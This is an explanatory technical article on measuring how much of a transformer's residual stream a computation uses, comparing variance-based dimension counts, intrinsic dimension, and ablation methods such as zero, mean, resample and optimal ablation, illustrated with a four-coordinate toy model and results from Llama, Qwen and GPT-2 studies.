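# How much of a transformer's residual stream a computation uses, and how ablation and attribution measure it

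## The residual stream and three meanings of using it

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a score for every token that could come next. At each token position, the network keeps one long vector, or list of numbers, called the residual stream. The network has a stack of layers, and each layer takes its input from this vector and adds its result to it.

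The residual stream holds 4,096 numbers per position in Meta's Llama-3-8B and 16,384 in the largest Llama 3 model, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). A given computation, such as working out which animal spins webs, may depend on only a small part of the stream. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal calculations produce its behaviour, measure the size of that part in several ways, and their results often differ. Much of the disagreement arises because "use" can mean at least three different relations between a computation and a part of the stream.

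### How the layers build up the vector

The vector at each position starts as an embedding, a list of learned numbers that stands for the token there. Each layer then makes two additions, one from its attention heads and one from its MLP (multi-layer perceptron). With h for the vector as it enters the layer, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the update in two steps:

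h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a weight for the current position and for each earlier one. It compresses the vectors at those positions to a much shorter length, takes their weighted sum, expands the sum to full length and adds it to the stream. In Llama-3-8B, each compressed vector has 128 numbers, which is the full length of 4,096 divided by the 32 heads in each layer.

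The MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to get a longer vector (14,336 numbers in Llama-3-8B), applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to 4,096 numbers. The intermediate values are the neurons. Each neuron has a fixed output vector, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes the MLP's addition as the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation.

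After 32 layers the stream therefore equals the embedding plus 64 additions. A final matrix converts it into one score per vocabulary token. Because this conversion is linear, Ferrando and colleagues can split each score into a term for the embedding, one for every head and one for every MLP. The equations omit normalisation, which rescales the vector before each layer uses it. For a fixed input this is close to multiplying by a constant, so most analyses ignore it, but the constant depends on the size of the whole vector.

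*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and whatever a layer adds stays there until another layer subtracts it. In wide models, Elhage and colleagues found that the token embeddings and the unembedding matrix were concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves most of the stream free for intermediate results. That space is still scarce, because by their count, at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, there are about 100 neurons in earlier layers for every dimension of the stream, and about 100 more in later layers that take input from it. Some neurons and attention heads may clear space by writing the negative of what is already there, though the paper found only hints of this.

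### Directions, subspaces, components and features

The basic architecture gives no reason to treat each of the 4,096 coordinates as a slot with its own contents. Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that one could rotate the whole space, counter-rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it, and get the same output from the model. Neurons inside an MLP are different, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which gives each neuron's axis a special status.

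Researchers therefore analyze the stream in terms of directions. A direction is a vector of length 1 in the stream's space. The activation is the stream's value in a particular run, and its projection on a direction is the sum of the coordinate-by-coordinate products of the two vectors. A later layer can read this single number in one step, because layers read the stream by computing such sums. A subspace is the set of all linear combinations of a fixed set of directions. For example, a head in Llama-3-8B can write only within a subspace of 128 dimensions, about 3% of the stream's dimensions.

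A component is a part of the network that writes to the stream, such as an attention head, an MLP layer or a single neuron. Several components can write along the same direction, and one component can write along many directions.

Features are harder to define. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions and tentatively adopt the one in which a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. Barez and colleagues require a structure in the activation space whose activity predicts the presence of a concept and also has a causal effect on it. In most of the literature on the residual stream, a feature is a direction, and the projection onto that direction indicates how strongly the feature is present. Some known features instead occupy several dimensions or a curved surface.

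### More features than dimensions

In superposition, a model stores more features than the residual stream has dimensions by giving them non-orthogonal directions, few of which are active at once. If the directions had to be orthogonal, a stream of 4,096 dimensions could hold at most 4,096 features. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses the example of red, green and blue represented by directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. If only red is present, at strength 1, the projection on red is 1 and the projections on green and blue are −0.5. A nonlinear step that sets negative values to zero removes both errors. If red and green are both present at strength 1, each comes out at 0.5, which is too weak but recognisable. If all three are present at strength 1, the vectors cancel. The arrangement works as long as the colours seldom occur together.

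Elhage and colleagues showed in 2022 that small networks learn such arrangements in training. They gave a network two dimensions for five features of unequal importance. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

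The number of almost orthogonal directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) placed about 131,000 random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The largest cosine between any two of them was 0.10, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means identical directions.

He and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same width. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. The dictionaries had about 32,000 or 131,000 entries, with around 50 active at a time. The number of coordinates therefore differs from both the number of features a model can store and the number active at one moment.

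These figures do not measure how many features the model has, because He and colleagues fixed the dictionary sizes in advance, at 8 and 32 times the width of the stream, and also set the target of 50. The reconstruction is also incomplete. Substituting it for the real activation at one middle layer raised the model's prediction loss by 0.162. Barez and colleagues still treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Neurons that respond to unrelated concepts can arise without superposition, and dictionary methods can find interpretable features even where there is none.

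### What "use" can mean

Saying that a computation uses a part of the residual stream (a coordinate, a direction or a subspace) may mean that the activation occupies that part, that the output fails without it, or that the output is sensitive to it.

Occupation is the fraction of the activations' variance that lies in a given part of the residual stream, measured by running the model on many inputs and recording the activations. The weakness of this measure is that it doesn't take into account what later layers do with the activations. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) distinguishes the variance a feature explains from its computational role, which is its contribution to the output once the network has computed the feature's value.

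The two can differ greatly. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to classify its inputs by two independent properties, one simple and one complex. It classified both correctly on unseen data, using the same kind of linear classification for each in its last step. Yet in the layer just before that step, the simple property accounted for over 50% of the variance and the complex one for around 5%. The gap narrowed when the network learned the complex property first, so part of it came from the order of learning. This experiment used small networks and artificial data, but the paper reports similar biases in transformers.

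Ablation tests whether the output fails without a given part. The researcher removes or overwrites the part, runs the rest of the network and measures the change in the output. Unlike a variance count, this is a causal test, but its result also includes any response of the remaining layers to the ablation.

Attribution estimates how much each part contributes to the output while leaving the network intact. It usually uses gradients, which give the rate at which the output changes when a part changes very slightly. The estimate holds near the values from that run and may fail for larger changes.

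All three differ from being able to decode information from the activation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang et al., 2026) distinguishes information that a network represents from information that its later computations draw on, and cites work in which models encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require.

### An example with four coordinates

Suppose a model that answers yes-or-no questions has a stream of only four coordinates, h₁ to h₄, and no normalisation. Its later layers compute a score

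y = 20·h₂ + max(h₃, h₄)

and the model answers yes when y is above zero. Over the normal range of inputs h₁ is −10 or 10, h₂ is −0.5 or 0.5, and h₃ is 2 or 4, each value half of the time and independently of the others. Another component writes a slightly weaker copy of h₃ into h₄, which is always 0.1 lower.

| Coordinate | Values in normal runs | Share of variance | Change in score when set to zero | Change in score per unit of a very small change |
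|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | −10 or 10 | 97.8% | 0 | 0 |
| h₂ | −0.5 or 0.5 | 0.2% | 10 | 20 |
| h₃ | 2 or 4 | 1.0% | 0.1 | 1 |
| h₄ | 1.9 or 3.9 | 1.0% | 0 | 0 |

Nearly all the variance lies in h₁, which no later layer reads. A variance count would rank it first, and both ablation and attribution give it zero. (With normalisation it would have some influence after all, because its size would help to set the scale of everything else.)

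The coordinate h₂ determines the answer, although it has 0.2% of the variance. The score is 12 or 14 when h₂ is positive and −8 or −6 when it is negative. Setting h₂ to zero makes the score 2 or 4, so the model answers yes to every question.

The score follows h₃ in every normal run. Attribution detects this, but ablation barely does, because h₄ takes over when h₃ is removed and the score drops by only 0.1. Removing both h₃ and h₄ lowers the score by 2 or 4 points, which never changes the answer because h₂ contributes 10. An experimenter who recorded answers instead of scores would therefore conclude that neither h₃ nor h₄ matters.

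Something like h₂ exists in a large model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* splits the vector that stands for a concept in Claude Sonnet 4.5 into two parts. The first is a combination of a few directions, each associated with a vocabulary token, and the second is the remainder. The first part held a median of 6–7% of the vector's variance. Swapping only this part for that of another concept put the new concept among the model's five most likely outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when only the remainder was swapped at equal magnitude. The first part was expected to have some advantage because the paper derives the directions from their average effect on the output, but the difference is large for such a small share of the variance.

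### The unit counted and the range of inputs

The table depends on the choice of axes. If we replace h₁ and h₂ with two new coordinates at 45 degrees to them, (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and (h₁ − h₂)/√2, and adjust the later weights to match, the model behaves exactly as before. Each new coordinate holds 49% of the variance, and setting either one to zero changes the score by 95 or 105 points. Two coordinates now appear large and indispensable, although the computation still depends on the one direction with 0.2% of the variance.

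Counting directions instead of coordinates also changes the total. Since h₃ and h₄ rise and fall together, their variance lies along a single line, and the four coordinates vary in only three independent directions. Two components write to that line, so counting components would give two. In a real model, an activation with thousands of non-zero coordinates may be close to a sum of a few dozen vectors from a large dictionary, or most of its effect may come from one head. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis and checking it against evidence at neighbouring levels, because researchers tend to assume that a phenomenon is organised at whichever level their method gave results.

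The range of inputs matters as much. Barez and colleagues distinguish studies that look for the parts of a network behind a whole capability, over a dataset of queries, from studies that trace a single query. The same part may count as used in one kind of study but not the other. In the example, if the inputs include only questions for which h₂ is 0.5, the variance of h₂ falls to zero, but the score remains as sensitive to it as before. If the inputs also include some on which no component writes the copy into h₄, removing h₃ lowers the score on those inputs by the full 2 or 4 points. Similarly, in language models, later components partly compensate when an attention head is ablated, and Hu and colleagues note that the amount of compensation varies from input to input.

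## How many dimensions the activations occupy

Occupation is the easiest of the three meanings of "use" to measure, because it requires only recording activations, not changing the network. Published counts of occupied dimensions still range from about three to more than 90% of the stream's width, depending on the measure, the inputs and the part of the network.

### Counting dimensions from variance

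The usual method is principal component analysis (PCA). It subtracts the mean from a large set of activations and finds the direction along which they vary most. Each later direction is the one with the greatest remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones, until there are as many directions as coordinates. These directions are the principal components. The variances along them, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d for a stream of width d, are the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix and add up to the total variance. Rotating the coordinates does not change the eigenvalues, because PCA finds its axes from the data.

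There are several ways to turn the eigenvalues into a single count. One is to choose a share τ, such as 90%, and take the smallest k for which

(λ₁ + … + λ_k) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d) ≥ τ

Another is the participation ratio, which needs no threshold:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

If n eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is n. If they are unequal, the largest ones dominate, because the formula squares them.

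Suppose the activations in a four-dimensional residual stream have covariance eigenvalues of 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The eigenvalues sum to 10 and their squares sum to 65.5, so the participation ratio is 10²/65.5, or about 1.5. But the first component accounts for only 80% of the variance, so it takes two components to reach 90%.

A third measure, the effective rank, is e raised to the entropy of the singular values after each is divided by their sum. Singular values are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues, so the gaps between them are relatively smaller, and minor components count for more than they would if the measure used the eigenvalues themselves.

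| Measure | Result for eigenvalues 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Components for 80% of the variance | 1 |
| Participation ratio | 1.5 |
| Components for 90% of the variance | 2 |
| Effective rank | 3.3 |
| Components for 99% of the variance | 4 |

The two measures can differ far more in a wide stream. Suppose one of 4,096 components accounts for half of the variance and the other 4,095 share the rest equally. The participation ratio is then about 4, but it takes 3,277 components to reach 90% of the variance, so a dimension count means little unless the measure is stated.

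### Attention outputs and the whole stream

In *Attention Layers Add Into Low-Dimensional Residual Subspaces*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) measured what share of directions held 99% of the variance in several models' activations. The share was about 60% for attention outputs, the vectors that all the heads of one layer together add to the stream. It was above 90% for MLP outputs and for the residual stream itself, which collects the additions from all layers.

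The group switched to effective rank in a revision, *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), and again found about 60% for attention outputs and 90% for the other two. At a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the effective rank was 2,506 out of 4,096 for the attention output and 3,611 for the stream. It is somewhat reassuring that the two measures agree, but both give weight to small components, and a participation ratio could be much lower.

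In the same paper, the stream was not always nearly full, and its effective rank could change by about a third with the kind of text. In the middle layer of Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba, the stream had an effective rank of 3,140 on Chinese text but only 2,000 on computer code, where the attention output had 2,410. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, the stream also ranked below the attention output on a mixed English corpus, at 990 against 1,122.

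Wang and colleagues trace the low rank of attention outputs largely to the output projection matrix. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 128-number results of a layer's 32 heads, placed end to end, form a vector Z of 4,096 numbers, which the output projection W_O converts into the layer's addition to the stream, O = Z·W_O. For any unit direction e in the stream, the variance of the addition along e is a product of two factors:

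Var(O·e) = Var(Z·v̂) × ‖W_O·e‖²

Here v̂ is W_O·e rescaled to length 1. The first factor is the variance of the combination of head results that feeds direction e, and the second is how strongly W_O passes that combination on. Wang and colleagues computed both factors for every principal component of O. The variance followed the first factor among the top components, but among the last ones it fell mainly because of the second, which means W_O almost suppresses those directions.

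In the 2025 version of their paper, Wang and colleagues identified W_O as the primary cause of the low rank. In the February 2026 revision, they write that it strongly influences the low rank and further compresses what the heads produce. The abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML, also titled *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, attributes the low rank to overlap among the heads' output subspaces. These accounts are compatible, because each head's part of W_O determines the 128-dimensional subspace that head can write to, and thirty-two such subspaces can fill 4,096 dimensions only if none of them overlap. Why training leads the heads to overlap remains unexplained.

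Wang and colleagues also tested how many of the directions matter to the model's predictions by keeping only the top components of an activation and measuring the prediction loss. For attention outputs, keeping 39.1% of the dimensions was enough to reverse over 99% of the increase in loss caused by setting the whole output to zero. For the residual stream, the same recovery took 96.9%. The two percentages have different baselines, since deleting everything in the stream is far more drastic than deleting one layer's addition to it. Still, the model can do without a third of the directions in which an attention layer's output varies, which is evidence that activations occupy more dimensions than the model needs.

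### One text's directions in Llama-3-8B

The counts above pool millions of tokens from many texts. A single text might need far fewer directions, and an independent experimenter tested this informally on Llama-3-8B. The experimenter had the model continue a sentence about the meaning of life, collected the residual stream vectors at every token and layer, and ranked their singular directions by singular value. The experimenter then ran the model with its residual stream restricted to the top n directions and measured the probability it assigned to the same text.

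With 1,886 of the 4,096 directions, or 46%, the model gave the text at least as high a probability as the unmodified model did. The experimenter treated these directions as the subspace that the text uses, and compared the subspaces of four texts. Any two shared a fraction of the full space equal to the product of the fractions they each covered, to within about 1%, as randomly chosen subspaces would. For example, two random subspaces that each cover 46% of the space share about 21% of it, or roughly 870 dimensions. If the subspaces reflected subject matter, one would expect texts in the same language to share a common core and differ in the rest.

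A larger run gave a similar result, using over 1,200 texts that the model generated without a prompt. Even the least-used direction belonged to the subspaces of about half the texts. The experimenter concluded that Llama-3-8B has no dimensions reserved for particular domains, but thought that some must favour certain topics, because adding vectors to the stream can steer a model's output.

The experimenter presented this as a beginner's null result from a few days' work and limited the claims to one method on one model. Several choices were arbitrary, including ranking directions by size instead of by their effect on the text's probability, and counting each direction as either used or unused. Most of the 1,200 texts were mathematics. When the model confined to 1,886 directions wrote new text, the content was related to the original but the grammar was partly broken. Those directions were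 therefore enough to reproduce one text but not to preserve the model's general ability.

The method would also miss a small topic-specific subspace. If ten of one text's 1,886 directions were absent from another's, the expected overlap would fall by only about five dimensions out of 870, which is within the error. Pooling all 32 layers also raises the count, because a direction that matters at one layer is then included in the text's subspace at every layer.

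### Small models of a known process

The lowest counts come from transformers whose task requires little information. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025), Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues trained one-layer models with a 64-dimensional residual stream on sequences from a hidden Markov process, which moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. Their process had three states and three symbols.

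An ideal predictor of this process has to track how probable each state is, given the symbols so far. The three probabilities add up to 1, so two numbers are enough to specify them, and each possible set of probabilities, or belief, is a point in a triangle. Piotrowski and colleagues ran their models on all sequences of up to ten symbols and applied PCA to the residual stream activations. Projected onto the main components, the activations reproduced the pattern of points that the theory predicts within the triangle.

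Piotrowski and colleagues measured the variance after the attention layer and at the end of the network, for four versions of the process. The first three components explained over 90% of the variance in six of these eight cases and 89% in the other two. In one case a single component explained 96%. Both 89% cases came from the same version, in which the hidden state changes at every step. In that version, the influence of a past symbol alternates between positive and negative as its distance increases. Attention weights cannot be negative, so the model needs two heads with opposite effects. The researchers suggest that this may raise the dimension but leave the question open.

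The count is low because the process is simple. A language model has to track grammar, subject matter, tone and much else across its whole training distribution, so three dimensions in a toy model do not imply a similarly small number in Llama.

### Intrinsic dimension and reasoning

PCA counts straight directions, but activations may lie on a curved surface. Points on a circle vary in two directions, although one number, the angle, locates each one. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within a small region of the surface, which is one for the circle. A curve can wind through thousands of dimensions and still have an intrinsic dimension of one, so activations can have a low intrinsic dimension even when the PCA count is near the full width of the residual stream.

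Estimates rely on distances between neighbouring points. Doubling the distance from a point takes in about twice as many neighbours on a curve, four times as many on a surface and 2ᵈ times as many in d dimensions. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, use the estimator

d̂ = [ (1 / N(k − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ log(r_k / r_j) ]⁻¹

where N is the number of activations, r_j is the distance from activation i to its j-th nearest neighbour, j runs from 1 to k − 1, and k is 20. They recorded the stream at the latest position while models solved problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics questions. In Qwen3-8B the estimated dimension fell in the middle layers, and four other models showed the same pattern.

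In separate tests, the middle layers also added more information about abstract rules to the stream. The researchers used sequences such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which follow the same pattern in different words. Classifiers trained on one vocabulary were best at recognising the pattern in the other when they used the middle layers' additions. The identity of the visible word was harder to recover from those additions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these layers turn information about particular words into a more compact representation of relations.

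An earlier experiment found nearly the opposite profile. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) recorded the stream at the last token of 20-token extracts from books, websites and Wikipedia. Across five models of width 4,096, the intrinsic dimension was on the order of ten. In most of the models it peaked in the early to middle layers, usually between about layers 7 and 20. The peak grew during training and shrank when the researchers shuffled the words, which suggests that it reflects the processing of meaningful language.

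The two results need not conflict. For each estimate, Cheng and colleagues used one vector from each of 10,000 unrelated extracts, so they measured how texts differ from one another. Zhang and colleagues used up to 30 consecutive vectors from each of only 50 solutions, so an activation's nearest neighbours may often come from the same solution. Their estimate would then mostly describe how the stream changes within a solution, and for long solutions it covers only the opening. The estimate also depends on the number of neighbours used, because noise affects it at short distances and curvature affects it at long ones. Cheng and colleagues checked a range of distances and chose one where the estimate was stable.

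Other recent work is also divided on whether activations occupy fewer dimensions during reasoning. *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (2026) tracked the last token's activation through successive steps of inference and found that its path collapsed onto a low-dimensional surface, while the intrinsic dimension of the same models' embeddings stayed close to the full width. But *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) found that the number of principal components needed to capture 80% of the variance was similar for GSM8K and for general text from Wikipedia. The evidence for a lower dimension during reasoning therefore comes from the local geometry of the activations rather than from this linear count.

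### Why the counts vary so much

Much of the spread in these estimates comes from pooling activations across tasks and layers. If each of 100 tasks used its own ten directions, an experiment on one task would measure ten dimensions and an experiment on all of them would measure 1,000. Similarly, a computation that uses ten directions at each layer, but different ones from layer to layer, looks larger when all layers go into one matrix. The number of recorded vectors also limits the measured dimension. A text of 50 tokens, recorded at one layer, gives 50 vectors, which cannot span more than 50 dimensions however wide the stream is.

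A single unusual token can have an even greater effect. Many models develop an enormous activation at the first position of the text, often at least 1,000 times as long as the vectors at other positions. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* that this makes the activations of a text look almost one-dimensional. If M is the squared length of the first vector and R is the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, the largest component has at least M/(M + R) of the total squared length. If the first vector is 1,000 times as long as each of 100 others, that share is at least 99.99%, even if the other 100 all point in different directions.

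Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues confirmed the cause in Llama-3-8B by removing what the first MLP adds at the first position. The entropy of the components' shares, which is near zero when one component dominates, normally dropped to 0.02 bits but stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits after the removal. We may therefore learn little about the other tokens from a low count in the middle layers. Wang and colleagues excluded activations of extreme length for this reason, which is another difference between their figures and counts on a single unfiltered text.

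### Why variance cannot settle use

Even with an agreed measure and a fixed set of inputs, counting components by variance would not show which directions the model uses. In the four-coordinate example from the previous section, PCA finds one component along h₁, which no later layer reads, and a second along the line that h₃ and h₄ share. These two components hold 99.8% of the variance, so a 99% threshold keeps them and drops h₂, which determines the answer.

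Trained networks also have directions with substantial variance that later layers ignore. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) proposes an alternative to PCA that selects directions by their effect on later activations. Across five training runs, PCA included many directions in the final layer that were irrelevant to the computation, and the alternative did not. The difference was smaller in the middle layer, where PCA included about 14 irrelevant directions and the alternative included three.

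The small networks that learned one simple and one complex property show the reverse case. When Lampinen and colleagues plotted the top principal components, the activations clustered clearly by the simple property and showed no clear influence of the complex one. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* adds a causal test on networks of this kind. Changing the part of the activation that represented a property changed the network's answer about that property specifically, so the network did use the low-variance representation of the complex property. Flipping the answer took much smaller changes for the complex property, because its two values lie closer together in activation space.

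## What ablation measures when part of the stream is removed

Variance cannot show which directions a network uses, so researchers test this with ablation. Two ablations of the same directions can give very different results, because the outcome also depends on what replaces the original values and on how later layers respond to a vector they may never have received.

### Removing a subspace, and the problem of overlap

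To remove one direction v, the experimenter subtracts the activation's projection on it, so that h′ = h − (v·h)v. For several directions, written as the columns of a matrix V, the formula becomes

h′ = h − VV⁺h

Here V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, and VV⁺h is the point in the subspace closest to h. If the directions are at right angles, V⁺ is the transpose of V and the formula subtracts the projection onto each direction. If they overlap, subtracting each projection separately would remove the shared part more than once, and the pseudoinverse prevents this.

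Afterwards h′ has no projection on any of the removed directions, but other features may have lost content too. Suppose that two features have the directions v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.8, 0.6), and that only the first is present, so h = v₁. The projection of h on v₂ is 0.8, and removing v₂ gives

h′ = (1, 0) − 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.36, −0.48)

Suppose two features have unit directions v₁ and v₂ with cosine 0.8, and the stream contains only the first feature, v₁. Removing the component along v₂ reduces the projection on v₁ from 1 to 0.36. If a later layer reads v₁, the output will change, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the model was using the second feature. In general, when two directions have cosine c, removing one also removes a fraction c² of a feature's projection on the other.

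The mistake can't be detected from the altered vector, because removing v₂ leaves (0.36, −0.48) whether h was v₁ alone or the sum of both features, (1.8, 0.6). One alternative is to subtract only the amount of v₂ that a dictionary of features assigns to the activation. This works only if the dictionary is right. When h = v₁, that amount is zero, so h keeps its projection of 0.8 on v₂, which a later layer can still read.

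In superposition, some overlap between features is unavoidable. The overlap between any two random directions is small. Removing a direction that has a cosine of 0.10 with a feature removes 1% of that feature. These losses add up, so removing 410 random directions from a 4,096-dimensional stream removes about 10% of each feature on average.

### What replaces the removed part

Subtraction leaves the projections at zero, which is only one of the possible replacements. The general formula adds the corresponding part of some other vector r:

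h′ = h − VV⁺h + VV⁺r

| Method | Replacement r | What the part still contains | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | The zero vector | Nothing | What happens if the part is switched off completely? |
| Mean ablation | The average activation over a reference set of inputs | Its usual average | Does the output depend on how the part varies between inputs? |
| Resample ablation | The activation from another input, drawn at random | A realistic value that belongs to the wrong input | Does the part have to match its own input? |
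| Activation patching | The activation from a chosen, paired input | Whatever the two inputs have in common | Does the part carry the difference between the two inputs? |

All of these replacements leave the rest of the vector unchanged at the point of the change and let the later layers recompute. Experimenters also use them on components, overwriting the whole output of a head or an MLP.

A common test for patching uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which OpenAI's small GPT-2 model completes with "John". The model also runs on a second sentence that differs only in the names. If copying part of the state from that run into the first changes the answer, that part carried information about the names. The shared wording keeps the rest of the state consistent, but someone has to construct a suitable pair for every task.

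*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) writes a head's output as an average over prompts plus a deviation that depends on the input. Zero ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value, since there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for a component.

The measured effect of an ablation can come partly from the replacement. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) divides the damage into deletion, the loss of information about the input, and spoofing, the insertion of false or inconsistent information. It proposes optimal ablation, which replaces the part with the constant that least damages the model's predictions. A constant carries no information about the input, so any damage from zero, mean or resample ablation beyond that from optimal ablation must come from spoofing.

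Li and Janson compared the methods on every attention head and MLP of small GPT-2, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. By this measure, nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component did not come from lost information. The true share could be higher, because even the optimal constant may disrupt the later layers somewhat.

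The choice between zero and mean ablation matters less in some models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the 1% of units most associated with each grammatical phenomenon it tested, and compared the drops in accuracy from the two methods. The correlation between them was at least 0.988 in five models, including Llama and Mistral, whose units have averages close to zero, but only 0.541 in GPT-2, where the averages are often far from zero.

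### Necessity and sufficiency

Removing a part tests whether it is necessary. To test whether it is sufficient, the experimenter keeps that part and replaces everything else:

h′ = VV⁺h + (r − VV⁺r)

The results can disagree in either direction. In the four-coordinate example, h₃ is not necessary, because h₄ can replace it, but setting every coordinate except h₂ and h₃ to zero reproduces the score exactly. If an answer requires two facts held in separate subspaces, each subspace is necessary but neither is sufficient.

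An ablation that changes nothing therefore does not prove that the removed part is unused. Likewise, a successful sufficiency test shows that the model can work with a part alone, but not that it normally does. The experiments that restricted Llama models to the top directions of an activation were sufficiency tests.

Activation patching can test whether the original answer depends on a part of the stream, by copying that part from the paired run into the original run. Copying the part from the original run into the paired run instead tests whether it is enough to restore the original answer.

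Sufficiency tests are especially sensitive to the replacement value, because they replace almost everything. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) looked for small sets of components that could perform a task on their own. With zero ablation, the search had to keep more components to perform well. Zeroing even an irrelevant component can push relevant ones in later layers out of their normal range, so the search may keep a component only because it supplies its usual average.

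### Controls

A drop in task performance after ablation means little without a comparison, and the simplest one is to ablate the same number of random directions or components. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* reports that mean ablation lowered accuracy by 7.88% on average for the selected units and by 5.82% for random units. Most of the effect was therefore not specific to the selected units.

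The contrast was much clearer in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), which selected five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B for their role in solving GSM8K. Zeroing them lowered GSM8K performance by about 41%, and mean ablation lowered it by 36%. Ablating five random heads lowered it by about 6%, with a standard deviation nearly as large.

Removing random directions does not control for the size of the change an ablation makes. In a stream of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions hold on average 0.05% of an activation's squared length, but the top two principal components may hold most of it. Removing those components moves the activation much further and may do more damage for that reason alone. A better control moves the activation the same distance along other directions, as in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 experiment that compared two parts of a concept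 vector at equal magnitude.

Testing the ablated model on unrelated tasks is a separate check, needed because an ablation that ruins performance on everything will also ruin it on the task of interest. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* reports that removing the five Llama heads lowered performance on a set of general tasks by only about 1% with either method. A size-matched control would not have shown this, and neither check replaces the other.

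### States the network never normally enters

Training adjusts a network only for the activations that occur in training, so its response to other activations may be arbitrary. In the four-coordinate example, h₂ averages zero but is never zero, so zero and mean ablation both set it to a value that never occurs. This does reduce accuracy, but the resulting bias towards yes comes from the other terms in the score, so it isn't evidence of what h₂ encoded.

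Even a realistic replacement may create a combination of values that never occurs in a real run. Resample ablation replaces part of the stream with its value from a run on a different input, while the remaining coordinates still carry information about the original input.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations away from the model's natural distribution. Some published experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15. The paper calls such a divergence harmless if it does not affect the conclusion about the natural computation, and pernicious if it makes the network behave in a way that misrepresents that computation, for example by activating a dormant direction.

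Distance from normal activations is therefore a poor guide to whether an intervention misleads. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tests this by adding to a real model pathways that have no effect on the benchmark prompts, so that it is known whether an intervention has used the wrong mechanism. According to the paper, an earlier training penalty for unnatural activations reduces overall divergence but does not target the pernicious part.

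### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

Zero ablation can be badly misleading for a few coordinates of the residual stream. In 2021, *BERT Busters* reported that disabling a handful of outlier dimensions in BERT, an early transformer from Google, severely damaged its predictions. The change affected fewer than 0.001% of the model's weights, and disabling the same number of random dimensions had almost no effect. If random directions were the only control, these outliers would look like the most important coordinates in the model.

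In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) traced the very large activations that distort some dimension counts to a few coordinates. LLaMA2-7B has two such coordinates, which take these values at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest value was about 2,600, while the median magnitude was 0.2. These massive activations are single numbers at particular tokens, whereas outlier dimensions are large at many tokens. In LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B, the massive activations did not occur in the outlier dimensions.

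The team set the massive activations to fixed values at the layer where they first appear, then measured perplexity (a measure of prediction error; lower is better) and accuracy on five question-answering tests.

| Intervention | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
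| Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

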